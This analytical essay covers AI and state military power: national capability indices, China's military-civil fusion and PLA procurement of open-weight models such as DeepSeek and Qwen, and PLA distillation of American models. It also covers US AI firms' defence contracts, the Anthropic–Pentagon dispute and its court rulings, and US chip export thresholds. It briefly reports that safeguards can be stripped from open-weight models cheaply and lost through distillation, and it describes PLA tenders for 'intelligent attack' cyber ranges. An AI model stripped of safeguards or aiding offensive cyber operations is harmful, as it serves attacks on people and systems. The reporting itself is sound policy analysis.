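Scholars who compare states often build the link between growth and military strength into their measures. The best-known is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* now gives for every year from 1816 to 2022. It uses six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Only the last two are military. The index is the average of a state's shares of the world totals:

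C = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Here each s is the state's amount of one quantity divided by the amount held by all states together. The Axis & Allies Wiki, a gaming site, reproduces some of the project's figures for 1914, apparently in thousandths of the world total:

| | Germany | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 236 | 48 | 1 |
| Energy | 157 | 38 | 12 |
| Total population | 56 | 27 | 374 |
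| Urban population | 138 | 57 | 0 |
| Military personnel | 122 | 112 | 65 |
| Military spending | 241 | 167 | 9 |
| **Average** | **158** | **75** | **77** |

If Germany had disbanded its armed forces and spent nothing on them, its score would have fallen only to 98, still well above the score of France with its army intact. The index counts industry as latent capability and ignores the time needed to convert it to military use. *The Composite Index of National Capability Score* (Ransom 2018) describes the index as an estimate of a country's ability to wage war, which an unarmed Germany would at first have lacked.

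China's population alone put its score slightly above France's, although China made almost no steel and spent very little on its forces. Beckley criticised such measures in *The Power of Nations* (2018) because they count a state's resources without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. He proposed multiplying total output by output per person. On Angus Maddison's estimates for 1913, China's economy was about two-thirds larger than France's, but its output per person was only about a sixth as high, so Beckley's measure gives France nearly four times China's score. His measure may be a better guide to who would win a war, but it ties power even more closely to prosperity, because growth in output per person raises both numbers in the product.

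Neither measure includes intentions or location. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) explains that the index leaves out geography because geography's effects depend on which two states are compared. It notes that island states rely on sea power and so seem less able to invade, while landlocked states need large armies that often look threatening. An analyst can use the index to estimate how much force a state might eventually raise, but would need other evidence to judge whom that force might be used against.

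### Must abundance frighten?

Crowe wrote that the danger from a dominant neighbour was "directly proportionate" both to its power and efficiency and to its ambitions. Read literally, this means that a state with no ambition to dominate would pose no danger, however rich it became. Growth affects how much there is to fear from an ambitious state, but observers infer the ambition from evidence such as fleets, railways and diplomatic conduct.

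A rival's growth can still make a government more afraid, even when that other evidence hasn't changed. If AI made a rival ten times as powerful relative to its neighbours, they would have to lower their estimate of its ambition by nine-tenths to feel as safe as before. Few governments could reassure their neighbours that much.

The capability index measures each state's share of the world total, so no score would change if all states grew equally in Drexler's example of a thousandfold expansion. Rapid AI growth in one country would change the scores, although a new data centre would affect them mainly through its energy use. Equal growth would still leave some danger, since all sides could afford far more destructive weapons.

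In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley argued that rising states tend to become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad when growth slows after a long boom. If he is right, a rival whose AI economy keeps growing may be less dangerous in the near term than one whose boom has ended, because it has less reason to seize by force what it expects to gain by waiting. Crowe would have replied that waiting could give the rival the dominant position that Britain feared.

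## China's military-civil fusion and how Americans read it

China's official policy of military-civil fusion aims to connect the civilian and defence economies so that each can draw on the other. Beijing openly wants its civilian technology to strengthen its forces, but American analysts still have to infer the results, because governments often get less than they order. Americans who have studied the policy disagree about how much of it China has carried out.

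### What the policy orders

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, traces the policy to a narrower effort in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. He hoped this would help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping then made it a national strategy with a much larger role for the civilian side. Companies and universities are now supposed to share technology with the PLA and compete for its contracts.

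CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a think-tank paper by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, describes the institutions involved. A central commission oversees the policy. Since 2015, more than 35 investment funds have opened to back companies connected with the policy, with a planned total of about $68.5 billion. Public websites advertise some military tenders, so companies without PLA connections can find them. The armed forces also set up a small group in Shenzhen to look for useful commercial technology, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does.

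Chinese companies have no general legal duty to take part in fusion, according to CNAS, though the party-state could make a company hand over its technology without a law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a narrower duty, requiring organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Beijing seems to have relied more on incentives than on force to get companies to take part in fusion. A company that wins a public military contract may gain subsidies, a better reputation and access to non-public contracts, which can pay better than civilian work.

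The simplest way for a civilian AI product to reach the PLA is a sale. Tengden's large TB-001 drone is one of the first complete military systems that a company outside state ownership is known to have supplied to the PLA, according to Defense One (2025). Universities also win contracts. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, including work on tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones.

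Open-weight models can reach the PLA without their developers' involvement. A military unit publishes a procurement notice for a system that runs a particular model. A contractor wins the work, downloads the weights, adapts the model and installs it on a network with no internet connection. The company that trained the model doesn't have to sign anything and may never learn that the PLA is using it.

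### From orders to results

In 2021 CNAS judged that fusion was still mostly an aspiration. State-owned arms makers kept their monopolies. Few private technology companies saw enough reason to take on defence work when commercial work often paid better, and those that tried struggled with licensing and secrecy rules. Some of the investment funds had apparently not spent all the money they raised, and some may have overstated how much they had. Kania and Laskai thought the leadership's forceful language reflected worry that reform was going too slowly. Chinese experts thought the United States had achieved more fusion than any other country.

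American officials often treated the policy as though China had already carried it out. The Trump administration used it to justify measures as different as banning Huawei from American networks and urging Google to stop working with Chinese partners. A May 2020 order restricting visas for some Chinese students and researchers defined fusion as actions to "acquire and divert foreign technologies". That describes technology transfer, which can contribute to fusion but is a separate problem.

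In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that military-civil fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States, especially in newer fields such as AI and robotics. The policy's importance does not mean it has been fully carried out.

The CSET study offers a way to measure progress. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024, using keyword searches and language models. They checked some of the models' output by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners. After counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations, the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

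About 250 of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but only about three each. Of the 15 biggest winners, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces.

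These figures can't show that most Chinese AI companies work for the PLA, because the study began with organisations that already did. If China had 5,000 AI companies, for example, and all 250 of the vendors were among them, only 5 percent of its AI companies would have won two or more of these contracts.

The private share may also be overstated. McFaul and colleagues think many of the 250 have informal or hidden ties to the state, and their data leave out classified contracts, which may go disproportionately to trusted state companies. They also can't tell whether fusion policy produced the pattern. The number of awards grew about 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

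A contract award shows that a supplier agreed to provide a system, but not that the system works. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years, which are evidence only of what the PLA wanted. To learn whether a system works and whether troops use it, an analyst needs evidence from exercises or operations, which China rarely publishes.

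Requests for particular models are easy to find, but their significance is hard to judge. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents in six months for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. The documents show that parts of the PLA want DeepSeek, but not how much of the PLA's work depends on it.

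### Learning from American models

The PLA's researchers have also drawn on foreign civilian AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in the summer of 2026. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links. The documents describe distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

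In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

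Two other examples are closer to combat. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, so the drones could navigate and help with targeting after losing communications. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. But AsiaOne names no American model as the teacher in either case. Distillation is a common way to make any model smaller, so these papers are better evidence that the PLA wants small models than that it relies on American ones.

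Cheung thinks Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models. The review shows that Chinese military researchers have found ways to learn from American commercial models despite the owners' restrictions. It is weaker evidence of how common this is, because a search for papers on distillation will mostly turn up researchers who used it. GPT-3.5 was also more than two years old when the paper from Unit 96941 appeared.

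Anthropic replied that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It warned that distilled models may lose the original model's safeguards. OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters. Moonshot AI rejected a separate accusation from the Trump administration that it had built Kimi K3 through distillation, and credited the model to its own innovations.

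In September China's commerce ministry called American complaints about distillation groundless, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry said developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Its response addresses the charge of theft but not the evidence of military use.

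### The House investigation

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the seven-month investigation drew on company documents, classified briefings and closed meetings with officials and researchers. Its main subject is American companies' use of the models, but it also cites Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them:

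| Date of notice | What the armed forces wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network that users could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May | Software and AI agents developed on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
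| 2 July | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July | A range where personnel practise cyber operations | DeepSeek |

Some of these are military only because of the buyer, since a civilian hospital or software company could have ordered much the same thing. The last is more worrying because the PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model.

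*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province for a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek. The notice contains the same two phrases. The notices may belong to one project or to several that copied the same specification, so an analyst shouldn't count them as two independent signs.

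The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists the investigation's subjects as Chinese models' origins, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and how companies acquire the models. The chairmen were not trying to measure how often the PLA uses these models, so they use the purchasing records as examples in an argument for restricting them. The CSET researchers, by contrast, set a rule for inclusion and counted everything that met it.

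The report's annex on Zhipu, a leading Beijing developer, says people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but do not say what anyone discussed.

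Visitors from such a bureau might have come to buy a product, arrange joint work, ask about a security flaw or give orders. Any of these would be a channel, but they imply very different things about the company. The report also has a classified annex, so the chairmen may know more than they published.

Airbnb told the investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had not paid any Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the report, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

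### How Americans interpret the evidence

The House chairmen come close to treating every Chinese AI company as a potential military supplier. Their report says, "Increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing." *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an earlier investigation by the House Select Committee on China, found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated a Chinese military company. A State Department spokesperson went further in 2025, saying DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025).

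The word "potential" makes this view hard to refute, because a company that has never worked for the PLA could start tomorrow. A weaker version of it is true of any country whose government can requisition goods in wartime. The claim about DeepSeek's willingness is easier to test, but a procurement notice isn't enough to settle it.

Kania and Laskai's view that fusion is patchy has held up fairly well. They wrote that the PLA was still to some extent cordoned off from China's commercial technology companies, which is harder to believe after the CSET study found about 250 vendors without declared state ownership. The small contracts and the state-owned companies at the top of the list fit their account better. The private suppliers may not be new, either. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), an earlier CSET study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy counted the suppliers in 343 of the PLA's AI-related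 equipment contracts from 2020 and found that most were private companies.

Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee in April that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI across the economy. He cited programmes to bring it into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Part of the reason is that Chinese developers have fewer chips and less money than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese developers have therefore concentrated on efficient models, wide adoption and robots.

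Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Even an industrial policy may not reassure a rival much. If Ding and Dafoe are right that armed forces gain most from a broad civilian industry, a successful plan to put AI in every factory would eventually help the PLA more than a few hundred small contracts would.

These three views can all be true at once, since they concern what Beijing could demand, what it has obtained so far and what it mainly wants. They would lose support from different evidence:

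| American view | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every Chinese AI company is a potential military supplier | Leading developers repeatedly refuse PLA work without losing state funding, licences or access to chips |
| Fusion is patchy and often aspirational | Private companies win a growing share of the PLA's AI spending, and their systems regularly appear in exercises and operational units |
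| Chinese policy is mainly about industrial use | Beijing takes scarce chips from commercial projects to give to the PLA, or makes military usefulness a condition of industrial funding |

Researchers could collect some of the evidence on private suppliers by repeating CSET's latest count each year. The other tests are harder. A company that had quietly refused the PLA would have good reason not to talk about it, and an outsider who saw no refusals couldn't tell whether companies were willing or afraid. Changes in Beijing's language are also hard to interpret. McFaul and colleagues note that it has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years, for unclear reasons. Beijing might have lost interest in the slogan or wanted to attract less attention, but they think its goals are unchanged.

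### Why a download reveals little about the developer

The House purchasing records are weak evidence about developers, as Airbnb's use of Qwen shows. Airbnb was able to build a customer-support system on Alibaba's model without a contract or a payment, and a PLA office could build a command system on it the same way. Neither use would show that Alibaba wanted to help the user. Keeping a model closed doesn't fully prevent unwanted use either, since Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5.

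Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent suspicion that a Chinese developer wants to help the PLA. If it does, there may be a 90 percent chance that a military notice will name its model. If it doesn't, the chance may still be 80 percent, because the model is capable, free, Chinese and able to run offline. Finding such a notice raises the suspicion only to about 22 percent.

Evidence that involves the developer's own staff can be much stronger. If half of willing developers and 5 percent of unwilling ones would sign a contract to support the PLA's version of a model, finding the contract would raise the suspicion from 20 to about 71 percent. The visits to Zhipu are probably evidence of intermediate strength, because an unwilling company may not be free to turn away officers from a military intelligence bureau. If 40 percent of willing developers and 20 percent of unwilling ones would receive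 such visitors, the visits would raise the suspicion from 20 to about 33 percent.

The decision to publish weights is ambiguous too. The House report notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and argues that Beijing wants foreigners to become dependent on its models. Chan describes open weights as a way for companies to win users around the world. A developer that wanted market share and one that wanted to serve the state would both release the model. Afterwards, neither could stop the PLA, or any other army, from using it. The House report says a user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, so they offer little control.

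The developer's motives hardly matter when judging what the PLA can do today, because a downloaded model works equally well whether or not its maker approves. They matter more for what the PLA might get next, because it would need a developer's cooperation, or an order from Beijing, to obtain unreleased models or have the engineers who built a model train it on military data.

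## American AI companies' move into military work

In 2023, a Chinese analyst checking whether an American AI company worked for the armed forces could start with the company's published rules. OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models, and Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. These promises didn't prove that a company avoided military work, but its own staff could expose it if it broke them. By May 2026, both companies had agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

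### From bans to contracts

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 but at the time kept a narrower rule against developing weapons. It has since joined a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, a use the company said was within its policy.

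American intelligence and defence agencies also began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors. Llama's terms had forbidden military use, but researchers linked to the PLA had built a military tool on an older Llama model. The ban had probably restrained American forces more than Chinese ones.

In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

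The largest step came on 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon expanded its classified AI work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", which covers both filling in forms and choosing targets. Some of the companies were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it was paying.

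In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) describes a wider trend that she calls "patriotic tech". Large technology companies already had military business before the policy changes, including Pentagon contracts worth an estimated $53 billion between 2018 and 2022, but they kept some public distance from the armed forces. Staff protests over Project Maven led Google to limit its involvement in 2018. Several large companies now take part openly. Bego attributes the change to government money, the prestige of military technology and a more dangerous world. She also sees an ideological side to it under the Trump administration, with companies presenting themselves as defenders of American power.

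### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic was missing from the May list because it had refused the Pentagon's terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the negotiation in unusual detail. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed military use of Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

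In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

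Defence secretary Pete Hegseth objected on principle, saying that no supplier should hold "veto power" over the armed forces, which already have to obey the law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had more practical worries. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told the Pentagon it did not object to that use, but Michael still warned that a hostile supplier could alter or disable a model during a war.

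Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that commanders can't be sure they can rely on a critical system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses of it.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

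OpenAI announced a classified deal within hours. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Bloomberg observed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised only "human responsibility for the use of force", which is close to existing Pentagon policy. The Pentagon had offered Anthropic some similar wording, but Anthropic thought the department could set the restrictions aside when it wanted to. Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed less about the limits than about who would interpret them.

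### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one made under the older law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

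On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority therefore held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. It reasoned that even without a remote switch, the company shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

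Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The evidence that anyone really feared sabotage is weak. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and news outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The worry about dependence is more reasonable, since a supplier can fail to provide what an army needs without sabotaging it. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do.

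Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November). By September, the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

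### How it looks from Beijing

Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo as an extension of American state power well before most of these contracts. In 2022, researchers at a PLA institute argued that China needed ways to disable or destroy SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites if they threatened its security. SpaceX is now one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's AI list.

The Chinese government has acted on similar suspicions. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio sells self-flying drones to the US Army and to civilian users. The company said its only customer in Taiwan was the fire service.

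These examples suggest that Beijing already gave little weight to civilian explanations, so the new contracts may have changed few minds. They don't show that every Chinese analyst thinks this way, because a researcher who found an American company harmless would have had less reason to write about it. Chinese readers could also learn that American companies and their government disagreed. *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), a news report in the state newspaper China Daily, described an earlier ruling in the dispute and mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance. A reader in Beijing might conclude that American companies act independently of their government, or that the government punishes them for doing so.

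Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A company eager for unrestricted military work would be unlikely to have accepted that loss, so an analyst can be fairly confident that Anthropic cared about its two limits.

The limits would do little to reassure China, though. One protects only Americans from surveillance. The other concerns autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, the kind of attack that gives a rival the least warning. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used its model, so Amodei could not have told a Chinese official from direct knowledge whether American officers were keeping to the terms.

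The refusal also did not deprive American forces of anything at first. They used Claude in the war on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, and they had months to find a replacement. One company's refusal does little to reassure a rival that fears the American state unless the other capable developers refuse too. If there were five such developers, and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time.

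A Chinese analyst also can't test the Pentagon's version of a model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, calling the technology "a fundamental black box", even though the Pentagon, unlike the analyst, had the model in its possession.

### Compulsion, openness and refusal

The American and Chinese arrangements differ less in what the state can demand than in what a company can do about it.

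| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | The Defense Production Act gives the president powers over companies' production. A June 2026 presidential memo bars suppliers from disabling or changing a model that troops depend on without approval | No general duty to join military-civil fusion, but a legal duty to assist intelligence work. The party-state can also apply pressure without a law |
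| Transparency | Court records, company statements and the press reveal a good deal. Classified uses and many contract terms stay secret | Public tenders reveal some purchases. Classified contracts and private pressure stay secret |
| Power to refuse | A company can refuse in public and sue, at a high cost | A company may be able to decline quietly, but a public fight with the PLA would be far more dangerous |

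Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but never did, so no court had to decide whether the Act could force a company to drop its terms. The threat still counts as pressure, as does Trump's warning of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. In June 2026 the government also ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and Indian developers lost access overnight, as Constantin reports.

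Some American officials describe the government's relationship with AI companies in terms that Beijing could easily quote. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after a ruling in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. He was talking about systems the military already uses, but a suspicious reader could still compare his statement with the House chairmen's claim that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. Bego thinks customers around the world may come to doubt foreign companies as Washington doubts Chinese ones. She calls her conclusions speculative, but Beijing's treatment of Skydio fits them.

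The two countries differ most in transparency. Anyone in Beijing can read Judge Lin's 59-page order, which quotes private emails between Amodei and Michael. Americans have no comparable record of what PLA officers discussed at Zhipu's headquarters. China can therefore judge an American company's willingness to do military work much better than the United States can judge a Chinese company's. If the appeals ruling stands, American companies' willingness will become harder to judge, because reluctant companies will have more reason to sign the same agreements as enthusiastic ones.

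### What a contract hides

A contract proves that a company does some military work, but it is much weaker evidence of how much, and it makes other evidence harder to interpret. The $200 million ceiling on the 2025 contracts is less than 0.2% of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in a single funding round in February 2026. This is good evidence that the military was not OpenAI's main source of money. But a model costs little to copy, so a contract's price is a poor measure of its military value.

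Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an American developer has a large military programme. While the company bans military work, a job advertisement that requires a top-secret clearance would be surprising. If half of companies with a large hidden programme would post one, but only 2 percent of other companies would, seeing one would raise the analyst's estimate to 86 percent. Finding none would lower it to about 11 percent.

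Once the company has an open military contract, it needs cleared staff whether its military programme is large or small. If the chance that it advertises for them is now 95 percent with a large programme and 90 percent with a small one, finding an advertisement raises the analyst's suspicion of a large programme only from 20 to 21 percent. The analyst will also rarely find no advertisement, which would be reassuring. Visits by generals, secure rooms and engineers who can't discuss their work have become weak evidence for the same reason. They would once have suggested that a civilian company was hiding something, but now they also fit a company that has a modest military contract and sells mostly to banks.

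The ban was useful as evidence only while someone was likely to expose a breach. In 2018 Google's staff objected to a single Pentagon project, and the company gave way. Employees who have accepted that their company does military work have less reason to protest when that work expands, so outsiders may not hear about it.

The government-owned data centres that the Pentagon wants would only partly restore the distinction. Classified training there would probably start from models that companies had already trained in their commercial data centres, so a military model could begin at a site that never ran a military task.

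## Why export controls struggle to define military AI

An analyst can estimate a 20 percent chance that a rival's AI programme is military, but a licensing officer must either approve or block a shipment. Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or know-how abroad, so officials must decide in advance what counts as dangerous. They can define it by technical property (such as a computer's speed), by end use (what the buyer will do with the goods), or by end user (who the buyer is).

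The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, defines controlled goods mainly by their technical properties. Its 42 member states, which include the United States and Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each applies the lists through its own laws. Any member can block a change to the lists, and the United States has written its main AI chip rules outside the arrangement. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list of goods and an Entity List of foreign organisations, and writes rules about end use.

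Export limits based on computer speed have covered machines they weren't meant to restrict before. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer popular with designers, was fast enough to count as a supercomputer under American export rules. The government soon raised the limit.

### A speed limit for chips

The chip rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

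Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the controls began, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same score.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a 600-gigabyte link. Nvidia kept the processor, slowed the link to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It changed the H100 in much the same way and called the new version the H800.

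In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several small ones. The new rules covered weaker data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

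Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit, and its density is 9 percent below the 3.2 limit.

The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed, a severe handicap in training. But a language model has to read its weights from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often matters more when it is writing an answer. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, that allows a single user at most 57 tokens a second on an H20 and 48 on an H100. The rule therefore allowed a chip that was better than the H100 at some work an army would want, such as running a finished model on intelligence reports.

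The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

| Date | American rule or decision | Nvidia's product for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 and a 600 GB/s link | A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Controls a TPP of 4,800 alone, and lower scores combined with density | H20, with a TPP of 2,368 |
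| April 2025 | Halts the H20 and limits memory speed to about 1,400 GB/s | RTX Pro 6000D, with memory just under the limit |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | H20 |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for chips with a TPP under 21,000 | H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 |

Nvidia obeyed each version of the export rules, but officials had to keep changing them because a chip's speed is a poor guide to its use. The speed thresholds also miss the older chips that armed forces often use on the battlefield.

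### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews applications to export advanced chips from the United States to China. BIS had presumed it would refuse these licences, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS's two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, fall within these limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900.

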